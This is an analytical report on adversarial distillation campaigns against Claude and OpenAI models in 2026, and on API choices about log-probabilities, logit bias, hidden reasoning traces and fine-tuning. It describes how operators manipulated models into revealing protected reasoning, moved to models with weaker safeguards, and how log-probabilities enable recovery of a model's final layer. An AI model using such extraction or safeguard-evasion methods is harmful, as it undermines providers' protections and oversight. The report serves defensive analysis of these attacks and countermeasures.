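CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, put the dataset of worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of the exchanges' total would be about 8 to 21 times the size of R1's dataset, although CNAS concludes that even a third would exceed it "by orders of magnitude". The companies' shares were also very unequal. If all the exchanges were about the same length, DeepSeek collected between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset, and MiniMax collected at least 118 billion.

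### Larger counts in September

Anthropic's next figures were much higher. The table shows the campaigns for which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a count.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
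| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the increase. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It targeted Claude's reasoning traces, and Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train three versions of its Qwen models.

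The exchange counts measure how heavily the companies used Claude, but not how many of its replies their models learned from. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's replies as the work of its Kimi model. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

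The September cases also involved grading. Zhipu had Claude judge its models' outputs and score training data, and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of some answers. In one campaign, Zhipu collected solutions to cybersecurity problems from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them.

### OpenAI's account of July 2026

On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to extract what it calls protected reasoning, the traces that its models write but users do not normally see. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text in a visible form. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain access to stored conversations.

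*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that the campaign exploited and says other companies' models have it too. Anthropic described a similar weakness in its September report and blamed Moonshot and DeepSeek for exploiting it.

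This campaign was small compared with those Anthropic has reported, though the 16,000 prompts cover only two days. If each prompt had yielded one trace of about 3,200 tokens, the estimated average for GPT-5 mini, the campaign would have produced about 51 million tokens in those two days, less than 1% of R1's dataset. OpenAI's more capable models may write much longer traces.

OpenAI said that individuals working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity and that it was unclear whether the rest was related. It published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

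Anthropic had given more detail in February. It said it had matched network addresses and data attached to the requests, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their services. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. These details make its claim easier to judge than OpenAI's, but outsiders cannot examine either company's records.

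### Methods that need only text

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides adversarial distillation into five methods. Three target a model's reasoning by getting the model to write it out, to criticise and improve reasoning from elsewhere, or to explain how it grades an answer. The fourth trains a student until a second model can't tell the student's replies from the teacher's, as in the experiment that imitated GPT-5-Chat. The fifth and simplest is to collect the teacher's replies to chosen prompts as training data. CNAS adds data cleaning to the list, which fits Zhipu's use of Claude.

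All of these methods also have harmless uses, which makes distillation hard to detect. A student may ask for the reasoning behind an answer, and a software company may use a model to grade its own chatbot. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

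None of the five methods requires log-probabilities, and Anthropic's API does not return any. Anthropic counted more than 200 million exchanges across its two reports, so withholding log-probabilities did not prevent large-scale distillation.

The distillers could not get log-probabilities from Claude, so their campaigns don't show whether log-probabilities would have helped them. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, student models learned slightly more from written solutions with full logits than from written solutions alone. Probabilities would probably be harder to use if the student and teacher came from different model families, because the two would divide text into different tokens. Log-probabilities might have been more valuable for grading, because the distillers could have used them to get finer scores than the whole numbers in Claude's written replies.

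The campaign that OpenAI reported does not show whether distillers value hidden reasoning more than log-probabilities either. Its operators went after hidden reasoning even though OpenAI's chat API can return log-probabilities, but OpenAI's reasoning models may not support log-probabilities at all. OpenAI would also have had more trouble spotting a distiller that only collected replies with their log-probabilities, since ordinary customers request the same outputs.

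### What the defence figures measure

Providers have recently focused their defences on reasoning traces. In Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. These figures come from *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report by 许. In OpenAI's comparison, described earlier, full traces also mostly produced better results than summaries. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell how much of either score in Anthropic's test came from Claude.

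In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new safeguards had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic said their number was now "10 to 100 times lower" than before, in a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers could still be collecting as many final answers as ever. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction would be smaller if it has missed any methods.

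Even a 90% reduction in Alibaba's exchanges would have left about 15 million over the three months, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February.

Anthropic's safeguards have three layers, according to 许. The company limits access to the stored reasoning and restricts changes to the conversation that produced it. Classifiers then look for and block attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

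Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue through these measures, because the distillers it turns away are paying customers, and it puts the lost traffic at trillions of tokens. The classifiers also wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, and customers pay for those requests even though they are blocked.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in which simulated attackers tried to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, and in 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

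The test did not measure how much real distillers were collecting, and its result depends on which attacks OpenAI chose to include. A low success rate is also less reassuring if attackers can make many attempts and reuse whatever works, as Anthropic says one laboratory did. It is therefore important to limit repeated attempts, in addition to making each one less likely to succeed.

Neither figure covers training on final answers, which providers can't hide from paying customers. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) propose that companies subtly alter the replies they send to suspected distillers. The altered replies would be worse training data, but a legitimate customer flagged by mistake would also get them, possibly without noticing.

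Better safeguards at one company can also push distillers to another. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top publicly available model at the time, but found that the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

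O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for those tokens and because the reasoning often contains the first sign of a problem when a model is working on its own.

### Critics and denials

The dispute became international in July 2026, when the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3. China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment when he covered OpenAI's accusation in September, but reported no reply.

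Other critics found the complaint ironic, since AI companies have trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Lichtenberg (2026) put one such reaction, "How the turn tables", in the headline of *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the distillation took place.

The joint advisory, published on 8 September, supports the companies' account and goes further. It accuses six firms, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and describes distillation as the core of their AI development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows only that the firms thought the data was worth collecting, and a company can collect a lot of data that contributes little to its final model.

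Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile with known dates. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in late September 2025, and several others came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which could explain some of the discrepancy but not all.

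The agencies say of Kimi K3 that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's report, published two days later, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. The public evidence for the accusation against Moonshot, the most prominent one, is thin, though Anthropic may have left details out and the agencies may have their own sources.

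The companies making these reports compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic has used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. These interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, though they don't make the reports false. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts agree that Moonshot was involved and that reasoning was a target, which makes them somewhat more credible.

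### Missing campaigns and unmeasured gains

The counts include only campaigns that providers detected, and CNAS thinks the true volume is probably far larger. For instance, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic would normally see those conversations only as traffic from the original users. Campaigns run through cloud companies can also be harder for model developers to detect, because Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with them. Google has also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces, but did not name those responsible.

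Providers could also overstate the size of a campaign. Resellers mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and a provider might attribute too much of a reseller's traffic to one laboratory.

How much the student models gained is even less certain. To measure this directly, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the training data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science and coding than on abstract puzzles, but this would be expected whether they had learned from American models' answers or their developers had concentrated on the most useful skills.

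Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It is therefore plausible that the accused companies' models benefited substantially, but Anthropic did not run its test on those models.

CNAS argues that the companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation did not help them. It probably does help, since they kept going for months and adapted quickly to new models and defences. But their persistence is weak evidence of how much they benefit, because access was often cheap. Anthropic reports that resellers obtained some of it with stolen cards and stolen API keys. At such a low cost, the data would be worth collecting even for a modest improvement.

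## What providers expose, what they withhold and what each choice costs

The companies that distilled Claude had to work from text, because Anthropic's API returns no log-probabilities. OpenAI's API returns them for some models, but not for its most capable ones.

### Current documentation

The table shows what the two companies offered, according to their documentation in October and November 2026. The last column shows what someone gets by running an open model, such as DeepSeek's R1, on their own server.

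| Output | OpenAI | Anthropic | Open model on one's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | up to 20 per position, on some models | none | the whole vocabulary, for prompts and replies |
| Logit bias | −100 to 100, on models that support it | none | any value |
| Embeddings | from separate embedding models | none (refers customers to Voyage AI) | any of the model's internal values |
| Reasoning traces | summaries | summaries | complete |

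Anthropic lets developers send Claude requests written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores any logit bias and any request for log-probabilities. It reports no error, so a developer who moves a program from OpenAI to Claude gets ordinary replies with an empty log-probability field. The service also leaves out Claude's reasoning, though Anthropic's own API can return a summary of it.

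OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says users can request log-probabilities only when the model's reasoning is switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without reasoning, but users who want log-probabilities from them must give up the better answers that reasoning tends to bring.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new model for the hardest projects. TrustList's directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that this model also rejects requests to switch reasoning off. If OpenAI still returns log-probabilities only when reasoning is off, GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't return them either. Outsiders would then have to buy scores from cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna, which costs a hundredth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra.

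The API can also fail to return as many alternative tokens as its documentation allows. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the score of each chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

Other companies have exposed similar scores. In the commercial tests described earlier, Google's Gemini 2.0 and xAI's Grok 4 returned log-probabilities, and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus returned the top five. Those tests do not show what the three companies' newer models return.

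### Changes before and after the 2024 disclosures

OpenAI began restricting scores before researchers recovered the final layers of ada and babbage. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the company stopped letting users combine log-probabilities with echo, a setting that repeats the prompt in the response, in 2023, though each still worked alone. The combination had given users scores for text they supplied themselves, which Plugin's training, the full PMPO method and the standard way of marking multiple-choice tests all depend on.

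During the 2024 tests, both Google and OpenAI let users set a logit bias, and OpenAI accepted biases for up to 300 tokens. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, both companies changed their APIs to prevent recovery of the final layer or make it more expensive. The researchers say only that these changes resemble the defences they propose. OpenAI still listed both log-probabilities and logit bias in October 2026, so its fix did not remove either setting from the whole API.

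OpenAI's limit of 300 tokens, if it still applies, also restricts harmless uses of logit bias. The list that Cohen and colleagues learned for Llama changed the likelihood of 5,739 tokens that appeared in the steered replies, 19 times the limit.

Reasoning models brought a broader restriction. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces it to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. By July 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure service, listed log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models. OpenAI later relaxed the rule, and users found that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities when its reasoning was off. OpenAI removed that option again in GPT-6 Astra, its top model. Its *Changelog* lists the loss of log-probabilities among the changes developers should consider before switching.

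### Stated and inferred reasons

Some of the reasons are public. The 2024 changes were a response to the recovery of the final layer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they protect reasoning traces against distillation.

Neither company's documentation explains why its strongest models return no log-probabilities. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which also gives no reason.

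A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* believes, without offering evidence, that OpenAI used to calculate the scores it reported separately from those used to choose tokens. The user thinks OpenAI did this to hide special tokens (markers that structure a conversation) and eventually stopped. If the guess is right, the scores that OpenAI returned for older models were not exactly the models' own.

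Providers may also have a technical reason to withhold reasoning models' log-probabilities. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to the answer 42 in 60% of attempts and to 48 in the other 40%. Once a reasoning trace has reached 42, the model writes "42" with a probability of perhaps 0.99, so the reported score would suggest near certainty even though the model reaches that answer only 60% of the time. A provider might reasonably prefer not to return such a misleading number. But this cannot be the whole explanation if the same forum user is right that GPT-5-chat, which did not reason, also returned no log-probabilities.

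If providers restrict log-probabilities to prevent distillation, the restriction achieves little, because the reported distillation campaigns needed only text. Protecting the weights is a more convincing reason, since the researchers who recovered a model's final layer relied on log-probabilities. However, a provider can make that recovery harder without removing the scores.

### Ways to limit the scores

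The options differ in what they protect and in who bears the cost.

| Option | What becomes harder | What ordinary users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at the top k | reconstructing the unlisted probabilities | scores for unlikely answers |
| Rounding or noise | precise recovery of weights | fine comparisons between scores |
| Limits on logit bias | recovery of the final layer | some control over word choice |
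| No scores | every method that needs them | confidence measures and the cheapest audits |
| Account monitoring | collection on a large scale | privacy, and access if wrongly flagged |
| Altered replies | training on the text | some quality |

Capping the scores at 20 tokens has little effect on ordinary users. Someone who wants to know how confident a model was in its answer needs only the chosen token's score, and 20 alternatives are usually plenty. But the cap still leaves most of the probability visible. Returning raw logits for the same 20 tokens would hide more, but users could no longer tell how probable each token was.

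Rounding is also fairly harmless to them. If an API rounded log-probabilities to two decimal places, the 0.665 probability of *tea* would move by at most about 0.003. Noise can do more damage. If it added 0.5 to the logit of *tea*, the probability would rise to 0.766, and a program that sends every answer below 0.7 to a human reviewer would no longer send this one. Carlini and colleagues expect that enough noise would prevent recovery of the final layer, but they warn that it could make models less useful.

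They also suggest forbidding requests that combine log-probabilities with logit bias, since having both made the recovery about ten times cheaper. This would protect large models better than small ones. The cost for ada would rise from $4 to about $40, which is still too little to deter anyone, while the estimate for the chat version of GPT-3.5-turbo would rise from $8,000 to about $80,000.

A provider could instead limit how many logit-bias requests it accepts about any one prompt. The limit must not depend on the model's hidden size, or it would reveal that size. The provider would also have to store past requests and pool them across accounts, so that nobody could avoid the limit by opening several. Carlini and colleagues regard this record-keeping as a significant privacy risk. Limiting the scores alone may not be enough. Chen and Gong found in October 2026 that an API that hides all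 scores but still accepts logit bias can leak information about the model's weights.

A provider could also change the model itself. Adding a wider layer before the output, with a nonlinear step in between, would remove the softmax bottleneck, but for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the extra layer would need more than 10 billion weights. Disguising the model's hidden size by mixing in small amounts of random noise takes far fewer resources. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, making its hidden size of 768 look like 1,024. An outsider who measures a model's hidden size therefore cannot be sure that the result is the true size.

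Account monitoring doesn't change the scores, and it also works against people who collect only text. OpenAI asks, but doesn't require, businesses that build on its API to attach a stable identifier to each of their users, such as a scrambled version of an email address, so that it can trace abuse to one person without learning who it is. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* mentions several proposed ways to detect suspicious query patterns but notes that such defences have often failed when researchers tested them.

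### Altering the replies

None of the limits on scores affects someone who trains on the model's text. To hinder that, a provider has to change the text itself. In the best-known proposal, *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), the provider uses output reweighting to shift probabilities towards tokens that still make sense to a reader but would be bad for a student model to learn from.

The calculation starts from what training on a token does to a student. A training step on the token *x* moves the student's weights in the direction that makes *x* more likely. If *ℓ* is the student's loss on a test that the provider cares about, the step changes *ℓ* by an amount roughly proportional to

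$$\Delta(x) = \nabla \ell \cdot \nabla \log p_{\text{student}}(x)$$

This product is positive if learning *x* would make the student worse at the test. The provider does not know who the student is, so it calculates *Δ* on a small model of its own that stands in for the student. It then draws each token from

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(x)}$$

where *λ* sets the strength. In the tea example, suppose *λΔ* is 0.5 for *coffee* and zero for the other two drinks. The probability of *coffee* rises from 0.245 to 0.348, and that of *tea* falls from 0.665 to 0.574. A customer would hardly notice, but a student trained on many thousands of such choices would learn something slightly wrong each time.

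On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this lowered a student's accuracy from 52% to as low as 40%, while the teacher lost 4%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the student lost up to 44% of its lead over chance. That is a substantial effect, but a 4% loss is also large for a company whose models compete on small differences, and it would affect every customer. Altering only the replies to suspected distillers, as the three US agencies propose, would spare most customers.

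The protection may not last either. A September 2026 study found that some of these defences fail once the student is trained further. Similarly, in OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries, reinforcement learning made up for much of what the summaries left out. A company that distils a competitor's model would normally continue training its own model anyway.

A watermark also alters text, but does so to make the text identifiable later. Typically, the software favours certain tokens according to a secret rule, so that anyone who knows the rule can recognise a long enough passage. Anthropic says that text from Claude can carry a watermark, which may be missing if the user changes the sampling settings. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject most such changes. At best, a watermark helps a provider show where text came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from training on that text.

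### What users lose

In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer described using log-probabilities to judge how far to trust a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The developer had to remove the log-probabilities after switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and asked for another way to measure confidence.

Such a measure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. Suppose a developer checks 100 answers. The model gave 60 of them a probability of about 0.9, and 51 of those were right. It gave the other 40 about 0.6, and 20 of those were right. The first group's accuracy is 85%, five points below its confidence, and the second group's is 50%, ten points below. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which weights each group's gap by its size:

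$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

In this example, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07. The developer can see that the model is overconfident and correct for it. OpenAI checked GPT-4's probabilities this way in its technical report and found that they were well calibrated before the final stages of training and less so afterwards. Outsiders cannot repeat that check on a model that returns no probabilities.

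They can ask the same question many times instead, but this is expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so a 200-token reply costs one cent and a hundred of them cost a dollar, before any reasoning tokens. Log-probabilities need only one reply. But for a reasoning model, the hundred replies would be the better measure, because the model reasons afresh each time and the count would show the split between 42 and 48.

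OpenAI still returns log-probabilities for some speech-to-text models, but it will shut those models down on 26 February 2027. Microsoft describes these log-probabilities as a way to understand the model's confidence.

### Scores for narrow questions

OpenAI has also begun to sell a different kind of score through its Decisions API, which it made generally available on 22 October 2026. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as a service built on GPT-6 Luna for questions with a limited set of answers, up to ten times faster than the same model through the ordinary API. The developer submits a question with a text or image. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the service then returns the probability that a condition is true, chooses one of the developer's options, or rates the input against the levels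 of a rubric.

In an example from *Release* (Willison, 2026), the program sends a photograph of two pelicans and asks whether it contains any mammals, and the service returns a probability of 0.0. The software company Box uses the Decisions API to sort business documents and sends low-confidence cases to human reviewers. Box reports that the service was as accurate as the ordinary API and about five times as fast, but it tested only 30 insurance certificates.

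For many developers this could replace log-probabilities, and it avoids the misleading certainty that a finished reasoning trace produces. But if a developer uses it to check an answer from GPT-6 Astra, the probability comes from GPT-6 Luna and doesn't measure GPT-6 Astra's own confidence. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how well calibrated the probabilities are.

The rubric ratings are effectively reward scores. They reveal almost nothing about which words GPT-6 Luna would write next, so OpenAI gives away much less than it would with token probabilities. They are also cheap, at ten cents per million input tokens with no charge for output, according to Willison. If each graded reply came to 1,000 tokens with its rubric, the 1.2 million gradings in Liu, Yu and colleagues' training run would cost about $120. Price is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to commercial grading, although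 there appears to be no published test of how well a model learns from these scores.

### Audits and signatures

Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened both models' understanding of images. It announced the fix and advised customers to repeat their tests. Chauvin and colleagues' cheap log-probability checks can detect unannounced changes, but they cannot monitor GPT-6 Astra because it returns no log-probabilities.

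Some APIs offer a substitute for scores. OpenAI can attach a code called a "system fingerprint" to a response, which developers can watch for changes in how it runs the model. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible service leaves that field empty. Because the provider controls the code, an auditor who suspects the provider needs independent evidence. Methods that use only the model's text output can now do part of this auditing at a reasonable cost, so withholding scores makes independent audits harder but not impossible.

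Model signatures would be a greater loss. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model's outputs lie on a particular high-dimensional ellipse, which depends on the weights of its last layers. Someone who knows the ellipse can check whether a set of log-probabilities came from that model, even without knowing the prompt. This could help settle disputes over who produced an output, and could show that a company was passing off a cheaper model as an expensive one. Text doesn't carry the signature, so without log-probabilities a customer would have nothing to submit for checking.

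Withholding log-probabilities also limits researchers, who can compare the probabilities of two given answers on an open model but not on GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Findings about open models do not always hold for the strongest closed ones.

Despite these benefits, exposing scores creates a privacy risk unrelated to copying the model. *What do your logits know?*, published in April 2026, found that top-20 scores can reveal private information that the reply itself does not contain. For example, suppose a chatbot has read a confidential note that a customer is pregnant, and then recommends a drink. It may write *tea* whether or not it has seen the note, but the note could lower the probability of *wine*, and the scores would show the difference. This matters most when a business gives the model confidential material and passes the scores on to someone else. The business can avoid the risk by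 keeping the scores to itself, so the finding is a stronger reason for businesses to be careful about sharing scores than for providers to withhold them from everyone.

### Fine-tuning by the provider

Outsiders' methods exist because customers want to adapt models whose weights they cannot change. Sanctioned fine-tuning meets that need directly. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model's real weights on them, and the customer uses the result through the API without log-probabilities.

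In exchange, the provider sees the training examples, can refuse a job, and sets the terms for using the tuned model, which the customer cannot take elsewhere. A business with confidential data may be less willing to share a training set than to send a few prompts.

OpenAI is now closing this route. The company set out the timetable on its page of retirements.

| Date | Who can no longer start fine-tuning |
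|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | organisations that had never used it |
| 2 July 2026 | organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | everyone else |

Tuned models keep working after that, but only until OpenAI retires the model underneath. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* reports that customers could use written examples to tune only versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning to tune only o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026, and GPT-4.1 and its mini version on 14 January 2027. If the user's list is complete, a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day could use the result for about nine days.

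The timetable gives no reason for the decision. Users have guessed that OpenAI wants to save money (*OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*) or that it is short of computing power. In any case, OpenAI has not recently offered fine-tuning for its best models, and the model page for GPT-6 Astra lists it as unsupported.

The closure probably also affects the distillation that OpenAI permits, because its distillation product was designed to fine-tune a smaller OpenAI model on a larger one's output. Customers can still store a model's replies for use in that product.

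From January, most OpenAI customers who want to adapt a model will have to rely on prompts or on components outside the model. Those components work better with scores that the strongest models no longer return. Many customers will probably find it simpler to fine-tune a small open model, which in Xie and colleagues' tests usually did nearly as well alone as when combined with a larger one.
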